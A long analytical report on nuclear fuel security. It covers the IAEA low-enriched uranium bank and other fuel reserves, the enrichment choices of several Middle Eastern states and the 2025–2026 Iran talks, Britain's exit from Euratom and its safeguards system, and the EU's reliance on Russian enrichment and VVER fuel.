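American officials have a good deal of freedom in deciding whether a country has "good nonproliferation credentials", and could in principle count its plans for an enrichment plant against it. The IAEA's criteria are more precise, so a government can check in advance whether it is likely to qualify.

The weakest part of the IAEA's guarantee is the rule about issues before the board, which excludes a country while the board is considering a safeguards problem, even if the problem later turns out to be minor. Countries that supply fuel also sit on the board, so a supplier could cut off a buyer's fuel and, with enough support from other members, keep a safeguards complaint against that buyer on the agenda. The rule still has a purpose, since the agency could hardly send uranium to a government under investigation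 for diverting it. Iran was ineligible for this kind of reason when the Russian reserve opened.

A buyer from the IAEA bank must also agree to use the LEU only to make fuel for a power reactor, and to get the agency's consent before enriching it further, reprocessing it or sending it to another country, according to the IAEA. Euratom spent 18 years resisting this kind of consent right, although in this case an international body holds it.

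### One reactor loses its supplier

Suppose a country has one 1,000-megawatt reactor, no enrichment plant and a good safeguards record. It refuels every January with 24.3 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4.5%. Just after a refuelling, its only supplier stops deliveries over a political dispute. The reactor keeps running on the fuel inside it, so the country has about a year to find more.

The power company first has to try other sellers. If its supplier was one of the four big enrichment companies, it has three others to ask. The IAEA's criteria do not define how long the search must last or whether a very expensive offer counts as available. In its waivers for Russian LEU, the US government counts another source as viable if its terms, including price, are reasonable for the market, even if they are worse than before.

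If the search fails, the government asks the IAEA for 24.3 tonnes. The director general checks the five criteria, and the two sides sign a supply agreement. The country must pay before the LEU leaves the store. At the 2010 value of the Russian reserve, about $2.1 million a tonne, the bill would be $51 million. It would be considerably higher now because uranium and enrichment have become more expensive.

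The Ulba plant then prepares 17 cylinders, each with about 1.5 tonnes of uranium, and sends them by train. Kazakhstan has no ocean port, and the IAEA's transit agreements are with Russia and China. If Russia is the supplier that stopped deliveries, the receiving country may have to rely on Russia to let the replacement through, or use the Chinese route.

The cylinders go to a fabricator, which has to make assemblies for that reactor design. This may be the hardest step. None of the reserves includes finished assemblies, and the Russian proposal did not specify who would make them. If the reactor is a VVER, a Russian-designed pressurised water reactor, few fabricators may be able to supply it. The fabricator may also have to blend the uranium to adjust its enrichment, since a reactor usually needs fuel at more than one enrichment level.

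A fairly smooth timetable might look like this. Only the transport time has a precedent, the Orano delivery of 2019, and the others are assumptions:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Search for another seller | 2 months |
| IAEA decision, contract and payment | 2 months |
| Transport to the fabricator | 1.5 months |
| Fabrication and delivery to the reactor | 5 months |
| Total | 10.5 months |

The new fuel would arrive about six weeks before the refuelling. If the decision took four months instead of two, or the fabricator had a queue, the reactor would have to reduce its output or shut down until the fuel arrived, even though the bank had provided the LEU. A government that wanted a dependable guarantee would therefore also need a contract with a second fabricator or a year's worth of finished assemblies in store.

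Nobody may refill the bank in the meantime, so its stock sets a limit on how long it can help:

90 tonnes ÷ 24.3 tonnes a year = 3.7 years

The bank could supply three full reloads and most of a fourth, though the IAEA advertises only three. At the same rate, the Russian reserve would last 4.9 years and the American one 9.5. The US government says its reserve holds only six reloads, probably because many American reactors refuel every 18 months and take more fuel each time.

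Several years should be enough for one country to settle its dispute or sign with another supplier. Finding another supplier would be harder if a large one stopped serving many customers at once. Three countries with one such reactor each would use 73 of the 90 tonnes for their first reloads. Their payments would cover the cost of restocking, but the IAEA would have to buy in the same market where they had just been unable to get fuel.

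## Whether the fuel reserves changed any country's choices

No country is publicly known to have used any of the three reserves. The Ulba plant in Kazakhstan, which stores the IAEA's LEU, reported that nobody had requested any since the bank opened in December 2019 (The Astana Times, *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*). No later request has become public, nor has any delivery from the Russian reserve at Angarsk. The American reserve had received one application by 2024, which the applicant withdrew.

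The IAEA bank seems to be in good order. Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025) describes a September 2025 review of the bank by three IAEA staff and three outside experts. They concluded that the plant had all the necessary safety and security measures and recommended some improvements. They did not test how quickly the plant could send a year's fuel to a customer.

### Insurance, or a need nobody had

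An unused reserve may still be useful as insurance against a supply cut-off. It may also make a cut-off less likely, since a supplier gains less by stopping deliveries if the buyer can get LEU elsewhere.

Seven years without a request are weak evidence that no country needs the bank as insurance. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance each year that some country will have to use the bank. The chance of seven years without a request is then 0.95⁷, or about 70%. If the yearly chance were 20%, the chance of seven years without a request would still be about 21%.

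The less flattering explanation is that no country needed the reserves. Countries with good safeguards records can usually buy fuel from several companies. The countries most worried about a cut-off may not qualify for the reserves, or may want enrichment plants for reasons that have little to do with fuel.

The clearest test of these explanations would be a supplier cutting off an eligible country for political reasons. If the country quickly found another seller, it would not have needed the reserve. If it had to draw on the reserve, or if the supplier gave way because the country could do so, the reserve would have worked as insurance. Russia's invasion of Ukraine was not a good test, because the European power companies that moved away from Russian fuel chose to do so.

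Buyers' behaviour would also be useful evidence, since a company that trusted the bank could keep smaller stocks or use fewer suppliers. The best evidence that the reserves helped confinement would be a government dropping plans for an enrichment plant after the reserves opened and citing the reserves as a reason.

### Why four countries made their choices

The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in a 2009 agreement with the United States, and this commitment is now called the "gold standard", according to de Guzman (2026), in *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*. The Emirati government had published its nuclear policy a year earlier. Albalawi reports that the government wanted energy security and economic growth, and that it acted separately from its Gulf neighbours so that it could build faster. None of the reserves had opened by 2009, so they can't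 have caused the decision, but the government liked the idea and helped pay for the IAEA bank.

The UAE secured its fuel mainly by buying from several suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2023 Regional Workshop on Nuclear Energy and Nonproliferation* (2024) lists enrichment contracts with Orano, Urenco and a Rosatom subsidiary, three of the world's four big suppliers. Other companies provide natural uranium and conversion. The Emirati reactors would need a reserve only if several of these suppliers failed at the same time. But one South Korean company makes all the enriched uranium into fuel assemblies, and a reserve of low-enriched uranium would not help if that company stopped production.

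Iran's main stated reason for enriching uranium is that foreign suppliers are unreliable, and it cites its bad experience with Eurodif. Fuel reserves are meant to address this problem, but a country with an unresolved safeguards case can't draw on the IAEA or Russian reserve, so Iran couldn't use either while its case was open.

Iran's power programme also explains little of what it has enriched. Its one working power reactor, Bushehr-1, supplies less than 2% of its electricity, and Russia provides the fuel. Iran has agreed a $25 billion expansion with Russia, which Albalawi thinks would strengthen its case for keeping enrichment. But before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Mixing all of this with natural uranium at 0.711% to make reactor fuel at 4.5% would give:

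440.9 kg × (60 − 0.711) ÷ (4.5 − 0.711) = about 6,900 kg

That would run a 1,000-megawatt reactor for just over three months. In June 2026 a group of Gulf and European states argued that enrichment to 60% had no civilian justification (Massoud (2026), in *Gulf and European states raise concern over Iran's nuclear programme*). According to the Russian magazine *Profil*, Iran's security chief has since said that Iran plans to use the material in nuclear-powered ships and submarines (Церковный (2026), in *Иран не согласится на вывоз обогащенного урана за рубеж*). The IAEA bank could not meet that need either, because its customers may use the LEU only in power reactors.

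Saudi Arabia has no power reactors yet, but it wants to enrich its own uranium. In 2019 its energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said the country would "go for the full cycle" of fuel production. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would quickly follow if Iran developed a bomb. A fuel reserve can replace a missing delivery of low-enriched uranium, but it can't create a Saudi uranium industry or protect the country from Iran.

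The commercial case for a Saudi enrichment plant looks weak without foreign customers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's report puts the cost of enrichment for one large reactor, of the type used in the United Arab Emirates, at about $12 million a year in 2021 prices. A country with a few reactors would therefore save little by building its own plant.

The United States has tried to limit Saudi enrichment through a bilateral agreement. The two governments signed it in July 2026, and it was due to come into force in December, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). Saudi Arabia could get an enrichment plant if a two-year joint study finds that one would be commercially viable. If the United States then refuses, Saudi Arabia may not enrich alone or with another partner for ten years, de Guzman reports. The agreement gives Saudi Arabia access to American reactors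 and a possible route to enrichment, neither of which a fuel bank can offer.

Critics of the US-Saudi agreement think it concedes too much. It provides for inspection only of the plants built under it, and Saudi Arabia does not have to accept the IAEA's additional protocol. Squassoni (2026) warns in *The US-Saudi nuclear deal isn't dead* that the agreement could overturn 50 years of American non-proliferation policy.

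Jordan has also resisted American efforts to make it give up enrichment, according to the law firm Steptoe. Jordan has uranium deposits and a small training reactor, but no power reactor to fuel. It mostly wanted to keep its legal right to enrich and the option of using its own uranium. Countries can buy from the IAEA bank without giving up that right.

None of these governments is known to have changed its plans because of a reserve. The Emirates mainly wanted dependable fuel and got it from ordinary suppliers, while the other three wanted things a stock of LEU can't provide. This suggests that these countries, at least, didn't need the reserves. But all four are in one unusually tense region, and a government elsewhere that never considered enrichment because its fuel supply seemed safe would have had no reason to say so.

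### The plan to share enrichment with Iran

In May 2025, during talks with the United States, Iran reportedly suggested a joint enrichment company with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (L'Orient Today's *To break the deadlock, Iran proposes a regional nuclear consortium*). Staff from the partner countries would be at the plant permanently, and Americans might join them (RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*). These staff could raise the alarm if Iran changed how it ran the centrifuges.

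The American proposal that followed would have let Iran enrich uranium to about 3%, under IAEA supervision, until the shared company was running, according to Middle East Eye. The governments could not agree on where to put the plant. Omani and Saudi officials discussed an island in the Persian Gulf, according to The Boston Globe's *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment*. That would let Iran say it was still enriching uranium while the United States said the enrichment was not on Iranian soil. Iran planned to ask for one of its own islands, such as Kish or Qeshm. An Iranian official ruled out a plant outside Iran, according to Iran International.

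The plant's location would decide who kept it if the partners fell out. If it were in Iran, Iran could expel the foreign staff and keep the centrifuges, much as a Urenco partner would keep the plant on its own soil. The staff could warn of a breakout but couldn't prevent one. If the plant were in another country, Iran would again own part of a plant that another government could bar it from using, as with Eurodif.

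The strikes of June 2025 ended these talks. Responsible Statecraft's *Let's make a deal* argued afterwards that a shared company had become the best option for everyone, because the dispute over whether Iran should enrich at all was making no progress. Such a company became harder to arrange after 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Iran again and Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases in the region. The Emirates, one of the proposed partners, sided with the United States and Israel, according to Steptoe.

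### Iran's enriched uranium and the talks of 2026

After a ceasefire in April 2026, the negotiators focused on the uranium enriched to 60% that Iran might still have. Nobody outside Iran can confirm how much survived the bombing or where it is. In May, Kazakhstan's president told Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, that his country was willing to take the uranium if Iran and the United States reached a deal, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran's uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026).

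Kazakhstan was a natural candidate because it already hosts the IAEA bank and has experience storing nuclear material under safeguards. The bank holds only LEU, so Iran's uranium would have to be stored separately or diluted first. If the plan had worked, the bank might have contributed to confinement by helping to make Kazakhstan an acceptable custodian, a role its founders did not intend for it.

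In June, President Trump reportedly accepted another option, letting Iran dilute the material at home under UN inspection (Sputnik's *Trump Agrees to In-Country Dilution of Iran's Enriched Uranium* (2026)). Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on 18 June and gave themselves until 17 August to agree on the nuclear programme and sanctions, but they missed the deadline. In September, Iran was reportedly willing to dilute its highly enriched uranium and send it to a third party (Harisi's *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (2026)).

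By November Iran's public position had hardened. Mohsen Rezaei, the security chief, said that Iran would not send "a single atom" of its enriched material abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was still willing to negotiate over the uranium enriched to 60% as long as it stayed in Iran. The United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stockpile and not resume enrichment, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026).

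The talks remained stalled in early December. Araghchi said that diplomacy was still possible but that Iran was ready for war, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). Iran wanted the United States to meet seven demands or take other steps to build trust before holding technical talks.

A promise of reactor fuel could be a small part of an eventual agreement, but Iran's main conditions concern sanctions, frozen money and protection from another attack. More Iranian clerics and officials are also pressing their leaders to drop the country's pledge not to seek nuclear weapons, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future*.

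### Objections to the design of the reserves

Even a country that only wants fuel may find the reserves less useful than it expects. The IAEA bank's uranium suits standard light-water reactors, the most common type, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan and IAEA agreement to strengthen nuclear cooperation*. But a fabricator still has to turn it into fuel assemblies before a reactor can use it.

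Defenders can reply that a stock of finished assemblies would help far fewer countries. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's report also quotes an industry estimate that the world has far more fuel fabrication capacity than it needs, with several competing suppliers for most types. This is a good answer for many reactors but a weaker one for a new Russian-designed VVER, because reactor builders usually supply the early fuel.

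Every power reactor begun in the Middle East since July 2015, including those in Egypt and Turkey, is a Russian-designed VVER. A dispute with Russia could cut off both the LEU and the fuel assemblies. The report suggests that the region consider paying for a second fabricator, as the European Union has done for its own VVERs. For these countries, that might be more useful than a larger stock of LEU.

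The reserves are also small. According to the same report, each of the four Emirati reactors needs about 29.7 tonnes of fuel a year, so the IAEA's 90 tonnes would keep all four supplied for only nine months:

90 ÷ (4 × 29.7) = 0.76 years

The stock is a reasonable size for a country with one or two reactors that needs time to find another supplier. But the countries with the most reactors would lose the most electricity if their supply were cut off, and they would have to rely mainly on their own stocks and contracts.

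Another objection is that the reserves depend on host and transit countries. The best reply is that the three reserves are in different countries, so one political dispute is unlikely to cut a country off from all of them. For example, a country at odds with Russia could try the American reserve. This reply is weaker for a country that has quarrelled with several major powers, and such a country would probably need the guarantee most.

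No amount of stored LEU can satisfy a government that wants enrichment for prestige or security. Supporters can argue that a reserve still helps others judge that government's intentions, because the government can no longer claim to need an enrichment plant to secure its fuel. But this works only if the government qualifies for the reserve and has reason to trust it, and Iran did not qualify. A government that turns down guaranteed fuel may also want an enrichment industry rather than a bomb. Saudi Arabia openly gives commercial reasons for wanting to enrich, and Germany and Japan have enrichment plants but no nuclear weapons.

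## The United Kingdom's departure from Euratom, 2016 to now

The United Kingdom is the only member state to have left Euratom, so its departure is the only test of what happens to common ownership when a member with a large civil stock leaves. The referendum of 23 June 2016 was about membership of the European Union, and neither campaign mentioned Euratom. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, had made no plans for leaving it. In January 2017 the government revealed that it meant to leave Euratom too, in the notes to the bill that would authorise withdrawal from the EU.

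### Why Britain left both

Euratom is legally separate from the EU, but the two share the Commission, the Council, the Parliament and the Court of Justice. The Euratom Treaty has no exit procedure of its own, but its Article 106a applies many articles of the EU treaties to Euratom, including Article 50, which lets a state leave the EU.

In *The UK Brexits Euratom*, the law professor Steve Peers (2017) pointed out that many of the listed articles concern the shared institutions. If Britain had left the EU but stayed in Euratom, it would still have had members of the European Parliament, a commissioner and judges. Peers doubted that the drafters intended this, and thought the other governments were unlikely to amend the treaty to suit Britain.

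In *Brexit white paper confuses Euratom debate*, the nuclear lawyers Leech and Cowen argued that Article 106a creates a separate procedure for leaving Euratom, parallel to the one for leaving the EU. On this reading, notice to leave the EU had no effect on Euratom membership, and the government could have waited to leave Euratom until replacement arrangements were ready. The prime minister's letter of 29 March 2017 fits this view, because it gave separate notice for Euratom. Monckton Chambers' *The dangers of fission* (2017) suggests that ministers may have avoided claiming that leaving Euratom was legally necessary because someone could have challenged that claim in court. According to IEMA's *Government should delay departure from Euratom after Brexit*, Cowen told MPs that the motive was political, since Euratom's members must accept the Court of Justice's jurisdiction.

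Peers has the better argument about permanent membership, because the institutions Euratom shares with the EU would have made it very awkward. Leech and Cowen have a good point about timing. Britain did get more time, though by another route: it left the EU and Euratom on 31 January 2020, but Euratom's rules continued to apply there until the end of that year.

### What Britain had to replace

| Euratom's role | British replacement |
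|---|---|
| Inspecting civil sites and keeping the accounts | ONR, with new legal powers |
| Sharing a safeguards agreement with Britain and the IAEA | A direct agreement between Britain and the IAEA |
| Owning special fissile material | Ownership by the holders |
| Concluding supply contracts | Ordinary contracts, unless an EU company is involved |
| Making agreements with supplier countries | Britain's own agreements |
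| Running a common nuclear market | A cooperation agreement with Euratom |

The agreements with supplier countries were urgent. According to *Brexit*, a House of Lords committee report on energy security, nuclear power stations produced about 20% of Britain's electricity, and American law forbids nuclear exports to a country without a cooperation agreement. Leech and Cowen counted about 50 British nuclear agreements with other countries, more than 30 of which relied on Euratom's inspections. The suppliers wanted to know who would inspect their material, so Britain had to settle its inspection system while it negotiated the agreements.

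Britain signed a safeguards agreement and an additional protocol with the IAEA on 7 June 2018. It also signed new cooperation agreements with the United States, Australia and Canada, finishing with Canada on 2 November. Its 1998 agreement with Japan could continue, but the two governments had to adapt it to the new inspection system. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Report to Parliament on the Government's Progress on the UK's Exit* (2019) records that Britain had completed its own ratification of the IAEA, American, Australian and Canadian agreements by 19 December 2018.

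### Building an inspection system

The Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018 gave ONR responsibility for civil safeguards and required ministers to report to Parliament on their progress. The Lords had worried about a gap, and Viscount Hanworth, a member of the committee that questioned ONR, recalled an amendment that would have required the government to ask the EU for more time if any agreement was still missing shortly before departure. The final Act left ministers some discretion.

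ONR had ten safeguards staff in late 2017 and thought it needed another twelve to meet Britain's reporting duties. The Institute for Government estimated that matching Euratom would take 20 more inspectors, and that each would need five years of training. ONR estimated that training would take 12 to 18 months. By July 2018 it had recruited 14 trainees, and by the end of the year it had 16 safeguards officers and four nuclear material accountants.

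The new accounting software caused more trouble. ONR missed its deadline for choosing a supplier, and Sky News obtained a leaked copy of its internal list of risks, several of which were marked red. ONR (2018) announced in May that Axis 12, a British software company, had won the contract, with an American partner experienced in nuclear accounting. From January 2019 ONR processed operators' reports in parallel with Euratom and trained staff to do the work by hand if the software failed.

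ONR also had to decide what standard the new system should meet on its first day. Euratom's standard was higher than the IAEA's, and its inspectors had covered far more sites. The government at first promised to match Euratom on the day of departure, then said it would meet the IAEA's requirements first and reach Euratom's standard later. Mina Golshan, who led the work at ONR, said in the EU Energy and Environment Sub-Committee's *The Office for Nuclear Regulation's Brexit preparedness* (2018) that ONR aimed for results equivalent to Euratom's but did not plan to copy its methods. She explained that ONR also regulates safety and security, so it learns things about a site that Euratom's inspectors could not.

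ONR's *Regulating safeguards post Brexit* reported in February 2019 that there were enough inspectors to meet the international requirements if Britain left without a deal that March, but ONR was still working towards Euratom's standard. Political delays gave it another 21 months, and the new rules took effect at 11 p.m. on 31 December 2020.

The government first estimated that setting up the system would cost £10 million. A later assessment gave a figure of £28 million. The department told Parliament that the higher figure included running the system from April 2019 to December 2020, and that ONR's expected costs had not risen.

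The government expected costs to exceed benefits by £63 million over ten years, at 2017 prices, according to the energy department's *Post Implementation Review 2019 Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (DESNZ, 2023). The government paid for the first 15 months, and since April 2022 ONR has recovered most of its costs from the industry. Most of the operators that gave a figure put their costs at £400,000 to £900,000 over two and a half years, and none identified an economic benefit.

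### How title passed to the holders

The *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* (2020) defines nuclear terms and makes Britain solely responsible for the nuclear material on its territory (Articles 79 and 80). Article 81 requires Britain to run safeguards with "equivalent effectiveness and coverage" to Euratom's, so the higher standard became a treaty duty as well as a government promise. Article 82 requires it to honour the conditions that supplier countries had attached to material and equipment already in the country, or to agree other arrangements with them. Under Article 85, Britain remains responsible for its used fuel and radioactive waste in EU countries.

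Under Article 83, ownership of special fissile material in Britain passed at the end of 2020 from the Community to whoever held the right of use and consumption. Nobody had to move the material or pay the Community for it.

The terms are different for material in Britain that belongs to EU holders. Suppose a French power company had low-enriched uranium in an English store. The company became the owner, but the Community can still require it to deposit the uranium with the Supply Agency or in a store that the Commission can supervise. The Community can also conclude the contract if the company sells the uranium to a British buyer, and French authorities must approve any export to a third country. Under Article 83, the Community also has any other rights it would have had as owner. The Community thus kept its powers over the uranium after giving up title, which suggests that it had never needed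 title to hold them.

Japanese plutonium at Sellafield was probably unaffected. Article 83 covers only material that the Community owned, and the Court of Justice had ruled, in a case about Brazilian uranium, that the Community did not own foreign customers' material while a European plant processed it.

Britain paid nothing for more than 100 tonnes of plutonium, but it had to pay for Euratom's inspection equipment in Britain, which became British property under Article 84. The price was the equipment's value in the EU's 2020 accounts. Golshan had told the Lords in 2018 that ONR did not need the equipment to do its job.

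Ending Community ownership also required a small change in British law. Without it, the holders' right of use under Article 87 would have remained in British law, still tied to Euratom duties that no longer applied. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Special Fissile Materials (Right of Use and Consumption)* (2018) calls the change "purely a legislative tidying-up exercise" and describes Euratom's ownership as a sovereign right to decide on the final disposal of the material, above ordinary commercial and property rights.

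The only expected cost was for about 100 holders of the material to have someone spend between 15 minutes and an hour reading the new regulations. The estimated total was £410 to £3,430, or roughly £4 to £34 per holder. This isn't directly comparable with the £63 million for inspection, but the gap is large enough to show that British operators had depended on Euratom for inspection rather than for its ownership of the material.

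The Supply Agency's role also ended with little disruption. British companies no longer need its approval for a contract unless an EU company is party to it. Some existing contracts needed approval again, according to World Nuclear News' *UK government outlines implications of "no deal" Brexit* (2018), and the Agency promised to reassess them promptly.

### Britain as an outside partner

In December 2020 Britain and Euratom settled the text of a cooperation agreement, which the Council of the EU published. A political declaration two years earlier had set out what the agreement should cover. The two sides wanted easier trade in nuclear material and equipment, and planned to exchange information on safeguards, safety and the supply of radioactive isotopes for medicine. Britain would also keep access to European systems for sharing radiation measurements and emergency warnings, but as an outside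 country.

British operators now report on material covered by this agreement as they do on material covered by the American, Canadian, Australian and Japanese agreements. Britain has lost its vote on Euratom's rules. A House of Commons inquiry, *Brexit and the implications for UK business*, had concluded that having different rules offered no obvious advantages.

### How well the British system works

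ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* describes a system that runs without serious problems. Britain has 67 material balance areas, the units in which operators account for material, and more than 130 small holders such as universities. In 2025 ONR sent the IAEA over a thousand reports, totalling about half a million lines of data. It carried out 20 on-site inspections and asked for improvements after two. It also assessed 11 sets of documents, including two accountancy and control plans, both of which fell short. These plans, in which operators explain how they keep track of their material, have been the industry's main complaint about the new rules.

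The IAEA carried out 31 inspections at four facilities and told ONR that it was satisfied. But some records at British sites still differ from the reports Britain sends to the IAEA. ONR attributes the differences to converting domestic reports into the IAEA's format.

It is harder to tell whether the system matches Euratom's. Euratom carried out about 220 inspections in 2014, which took around 1,000 working days. ONR's 20 inspections and the IAEA's 31 together come to about a quarter of Euratom's total. Part of the drop may be reasonable, because Sellafield has stopped reprocessing and ONR can draw on what its safety and security inspectors know. Still, inspectors from outside the country now see much less of what British operators do.

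The DESNZ review judged the regulations "broadly successful". Of those who answered its questionnaire, 55% considered them moderately successful in matching Euratom and 33% very successful. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only nine. The respondents were the regulator and companies it regulates, which are poorly placed to judge whether the inspections are strict enough.

Viscount Hanworth had raised a related worry in 2018, when he learned that ONR certifies its own inspectors and that the IAEA does not approve national systems. He said that "we are judge of our own competence". Golshan replied that Canada is in the same position. That is true, but Canada has no nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material, while in Britain the agency chooses a few sites to inspect. The Commission had also been able to take Britain to court, as it threatened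 to do over Sellafield. ONR can prosecute a British operator, which the Commission could not do, but it cannot prosecute the British government.

The energy department is now revising the regulations to remove provisions left over from the transition and follow the IAEA's requirements more closely. Its review also recommended ending ONR's separate annual report on safeguards, on the grounds that other ONR reports cover the subject. Britain still pays for expert support to the IAEA, most recently through a £10.5 million contract announced by the national nuclear laboratory (UKNNL, 2026).

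### The plutonium at Sellafield

Britain held 140.9 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2023, according to IPFM's *United Kingdom plans to immobilize civilian plutonium* (2025). Britain owned 116.8 tonnes of it, the largest civil stock in the world, and Japan owned 21.7 tonnes. The IAEA's figure for a bomb is 8 kg, so Britain's share would be enough for about 14,600 bombs.

The plutonium stock came from decades of reprocessing used fuel. In 2011 the government preferred to turn it into new reactor fuel. In January 2025 it decided instead to immobilise the British-owned plutonium and eventually bury it. Immobilising it means fixing it in a solid material from which it would be very hard to recover. Michael Shanks, a junior energy minister, said that indefinite storage would leave later generations with a security and proliferation burden (World Nuclear News, *UK opts for disposal of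 plutonium inventory*). *Inside The Controversial Decision To Rid The UK Of Its Plutonium Stores* (Fraser, 2025) describes a dispute within government over whether to treat the plutonium as a national asset.

Engineers are comparing two methods for treating the plutonium. One makes ceramic pellets designed for burial, and the other uses heat and high pressure to lock the plutonium into a solid. The government allocated £154 million in August 2025, and by December Sellafield had turned the first can of plutonium residue into a stable waste form, according to IPFM's *A step toward the disposition of UK civilian plutonium* (2025). About 400 such cans await treatment, but they are a small part of the problem because most of the stock needs a process that engineers are still developing.

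Sellafield plans to repackage plutonium from older stores and move it to a newer one, starting in 2028. Britain and the IAEA have agreed to open the newer store to IAEA inspection so that the move does not reduce the amount of separated plutonium under the agency's safeguards.

Britain could have made the disposal decision without leaving Euratom. The government had already considered immobilisation in 2015, when the Community still owned the plutonium. Article 87 let Britain store the material or use it as fuel, and the Community had never used its title to press for either.

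### Whether ownership held Britain back

Britain rebuilt most of what it needed in about four years. It had unusual advantages, including a large nuclear regulator with 384 technical specialists and long-standing relations with the main suppliers. A smaller Euratom member would find this harder. Britain could not recreate an inspectorate independent of its own government, and the IAEA has only partly filled that role.

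Community ownership did not slow the departure. The government had assumed that the Community's title would lapse if Britain left without an agreement, and nobody had to test this assumption in court. The Community had little reason to resist, because Britain was friendly, already had nuclear weapons and had promised to keep inspecting the material.

A hostile departure would be harder to handle. If a member without nuclear weapons gave notice to leave, and the others suspected that it wanted its plutonium for a bomb, they could refuse to transfer the title. They might then win a claim in a foreign court if the plutonium ever left the country. But while it stayed in the departing state's own stores, guarded by that state's police, the other members would have to rely on diplomatic pressure, sanctions and the state's obligations to the IAEA. They would have all of these even if Euratom did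 not own the plutonium.

Britain's need for foreign fuel and equipment was a much stronger restraint than Euratom's ownership of nuclear material. If Britain had let its inspections lapse, it would have lost access to American reactor parts and Australian uranium, regardless of who owned the plutonium at Sellafield.

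## Europe's dependence on Russian enrichment and reactor fuel, 1990s to now

In 2023 EU power companies bought 38% of their enrichment from Russia, which also made nearly all the fuel assemblies for the EU's Russian-designed reactors. Members relied on Russia this much even though the Supply Agency has the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for nuclear material in the Community, which ought to let it stop them from depending too heavily on one foreign supplier.

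### Cheap uranium after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its successor states had more uranium and enrichment capacity than they needed, and they sold abroad at low prices. European enrichment plants could have supplied most of the Community, but not always as cheaply. Eurodif alone delivered about 9 million SWU in 2002, according to the European Commission (2004), but its technology was outdated and expensive. In 2024, EU power companies still paid about a quarter less for uranium from the former Soviet republics than for other uranium, according to the Euratom Supply Agency's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

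Each company could save money by buying uranium from the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics that includes Russia and Kazakhstan. But if they all did so, the whole Community would depend on one region. The Euratom Supply Agency therefore tried to limit the CIS share of deliveries to 20–25%.

Member governments backed a limit of about a fifth for both natural and enriched uranium in the Corfu Declaration of 1994, which they did not publish. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *USA calls for release of uranium agreement*, the United States later complained at the World Trade Organisation that the declaration closed 80% of the European enriched uranium market to imports, and demanded to see the text.

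### A German company tests the limit

In November 1993 the German power company Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems sent the Agency a contract to buy 400 tonnes of natural uranium from British Nuclear Fuels. This was nearly two years' supply for a large reactor. The price was low and the contract did not name the country of origin, so the Agency asked. The seller replied that the uranium would come from the CIS, probably from Russia. On 6 January 1994 the Agency signed the contract on the condition that none of the uranium came from the CIS.

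The company complained to the Commission that the Agency had to sign any contract with the correct paperwork, had missed its deadline of ten working days, and had no legal basis for a policy of spreading purchases among suppliers. It also pointed out that the treaty allowed gentler measures, such as emergency stocks, and that the Agency had never told companies what their limits were.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 February 1994* (1994) rejected all of these arguments. The Agency does not have to fill an order if there is a legal obstacle, and the treaty forbids it from giving any user a privileged position. The Commission considered that a company buying unusually large amounts of cheap CIS uranium would have such a position. The simplified procedure let companies negotiate their own contracts, but the Agency kept its right to refuse those contracts. The Community's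 1990 trade agreement with the Soviet Union also required market-related prices.

The company's strongest complaint was about secrecy. The Commission answered that industry representatives sat on the Agency's advisory committee and that the company's own staff had attended a meeting about the policy. The Commission preferred a range of 20–25% to a fixed quota because the Agency could then judge each contract on its circumstances. This flexibility was useful to the Agency, but it made it hard for companies to know in advance which contracts would be accepted.

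The company sued and lost. The Court of First Instance upheld the Agency's power to refuse contracts in *Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems v Commission* in February 1997, and the Court of Justice rejected the company's appeal in April 1999. As in the ENU case, the judges gave the Agency wide discretion, so it could limit Russian imports, but a company that wanted stricter limits would have had trouble forcing the Agency to impose them.

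### Why VVERs are tied to Russian fuel

The limit was hard to apply to countries that joined with VVERs already running. Finland joined in 1995, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia in 2004, and Bulgaria in 2007. Article 105 of the Euratom Treaty protects contracts that a company signed with a foreign supplier before its country joined, if the Commission learns of them in time. Power companies could therefore keep buying Russian fuel under their old contracts. When those expired, the Agency still had to make exceptions, because refusing a new contract might have left a reactor with no fuel it was licensed to use.

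Nineteen of the EU's 101 reactors are of Soviet design, according to the Ukrainian news site Lenta.ua's summary of a Financial Times report. Four are VVER-1000s, in Bulgaria and the Czech Republic. The other 15 are smaller VVER-440s, in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Finland and Slovakia. Slovakia loaded fuel into another VVER, at Mochovce, in June 2026, according to the environmental organisation Bellona (2026).

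Haneklaus, Vlček and colleagues, in *Dependencies of the European Union and the world on Russian nuclear fuel*, point out that a buyer can replace Russian uranium or enrichment fairly easily, but Russian fuel assemblies are harder to replace because they have to fit the reactor. VVER assemblies are hexagonal, while those in Western pressurised water reactors are square, so a Western factory with spare capacity can't simply start making VVER fuel.

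A new supplier has to design its fuel assemblies, test them and satisfy the national safety regulator. Operators replace only part of a reactor's fuel at a time, so the new assemblies must also work safely beside the Russian ones for several years.

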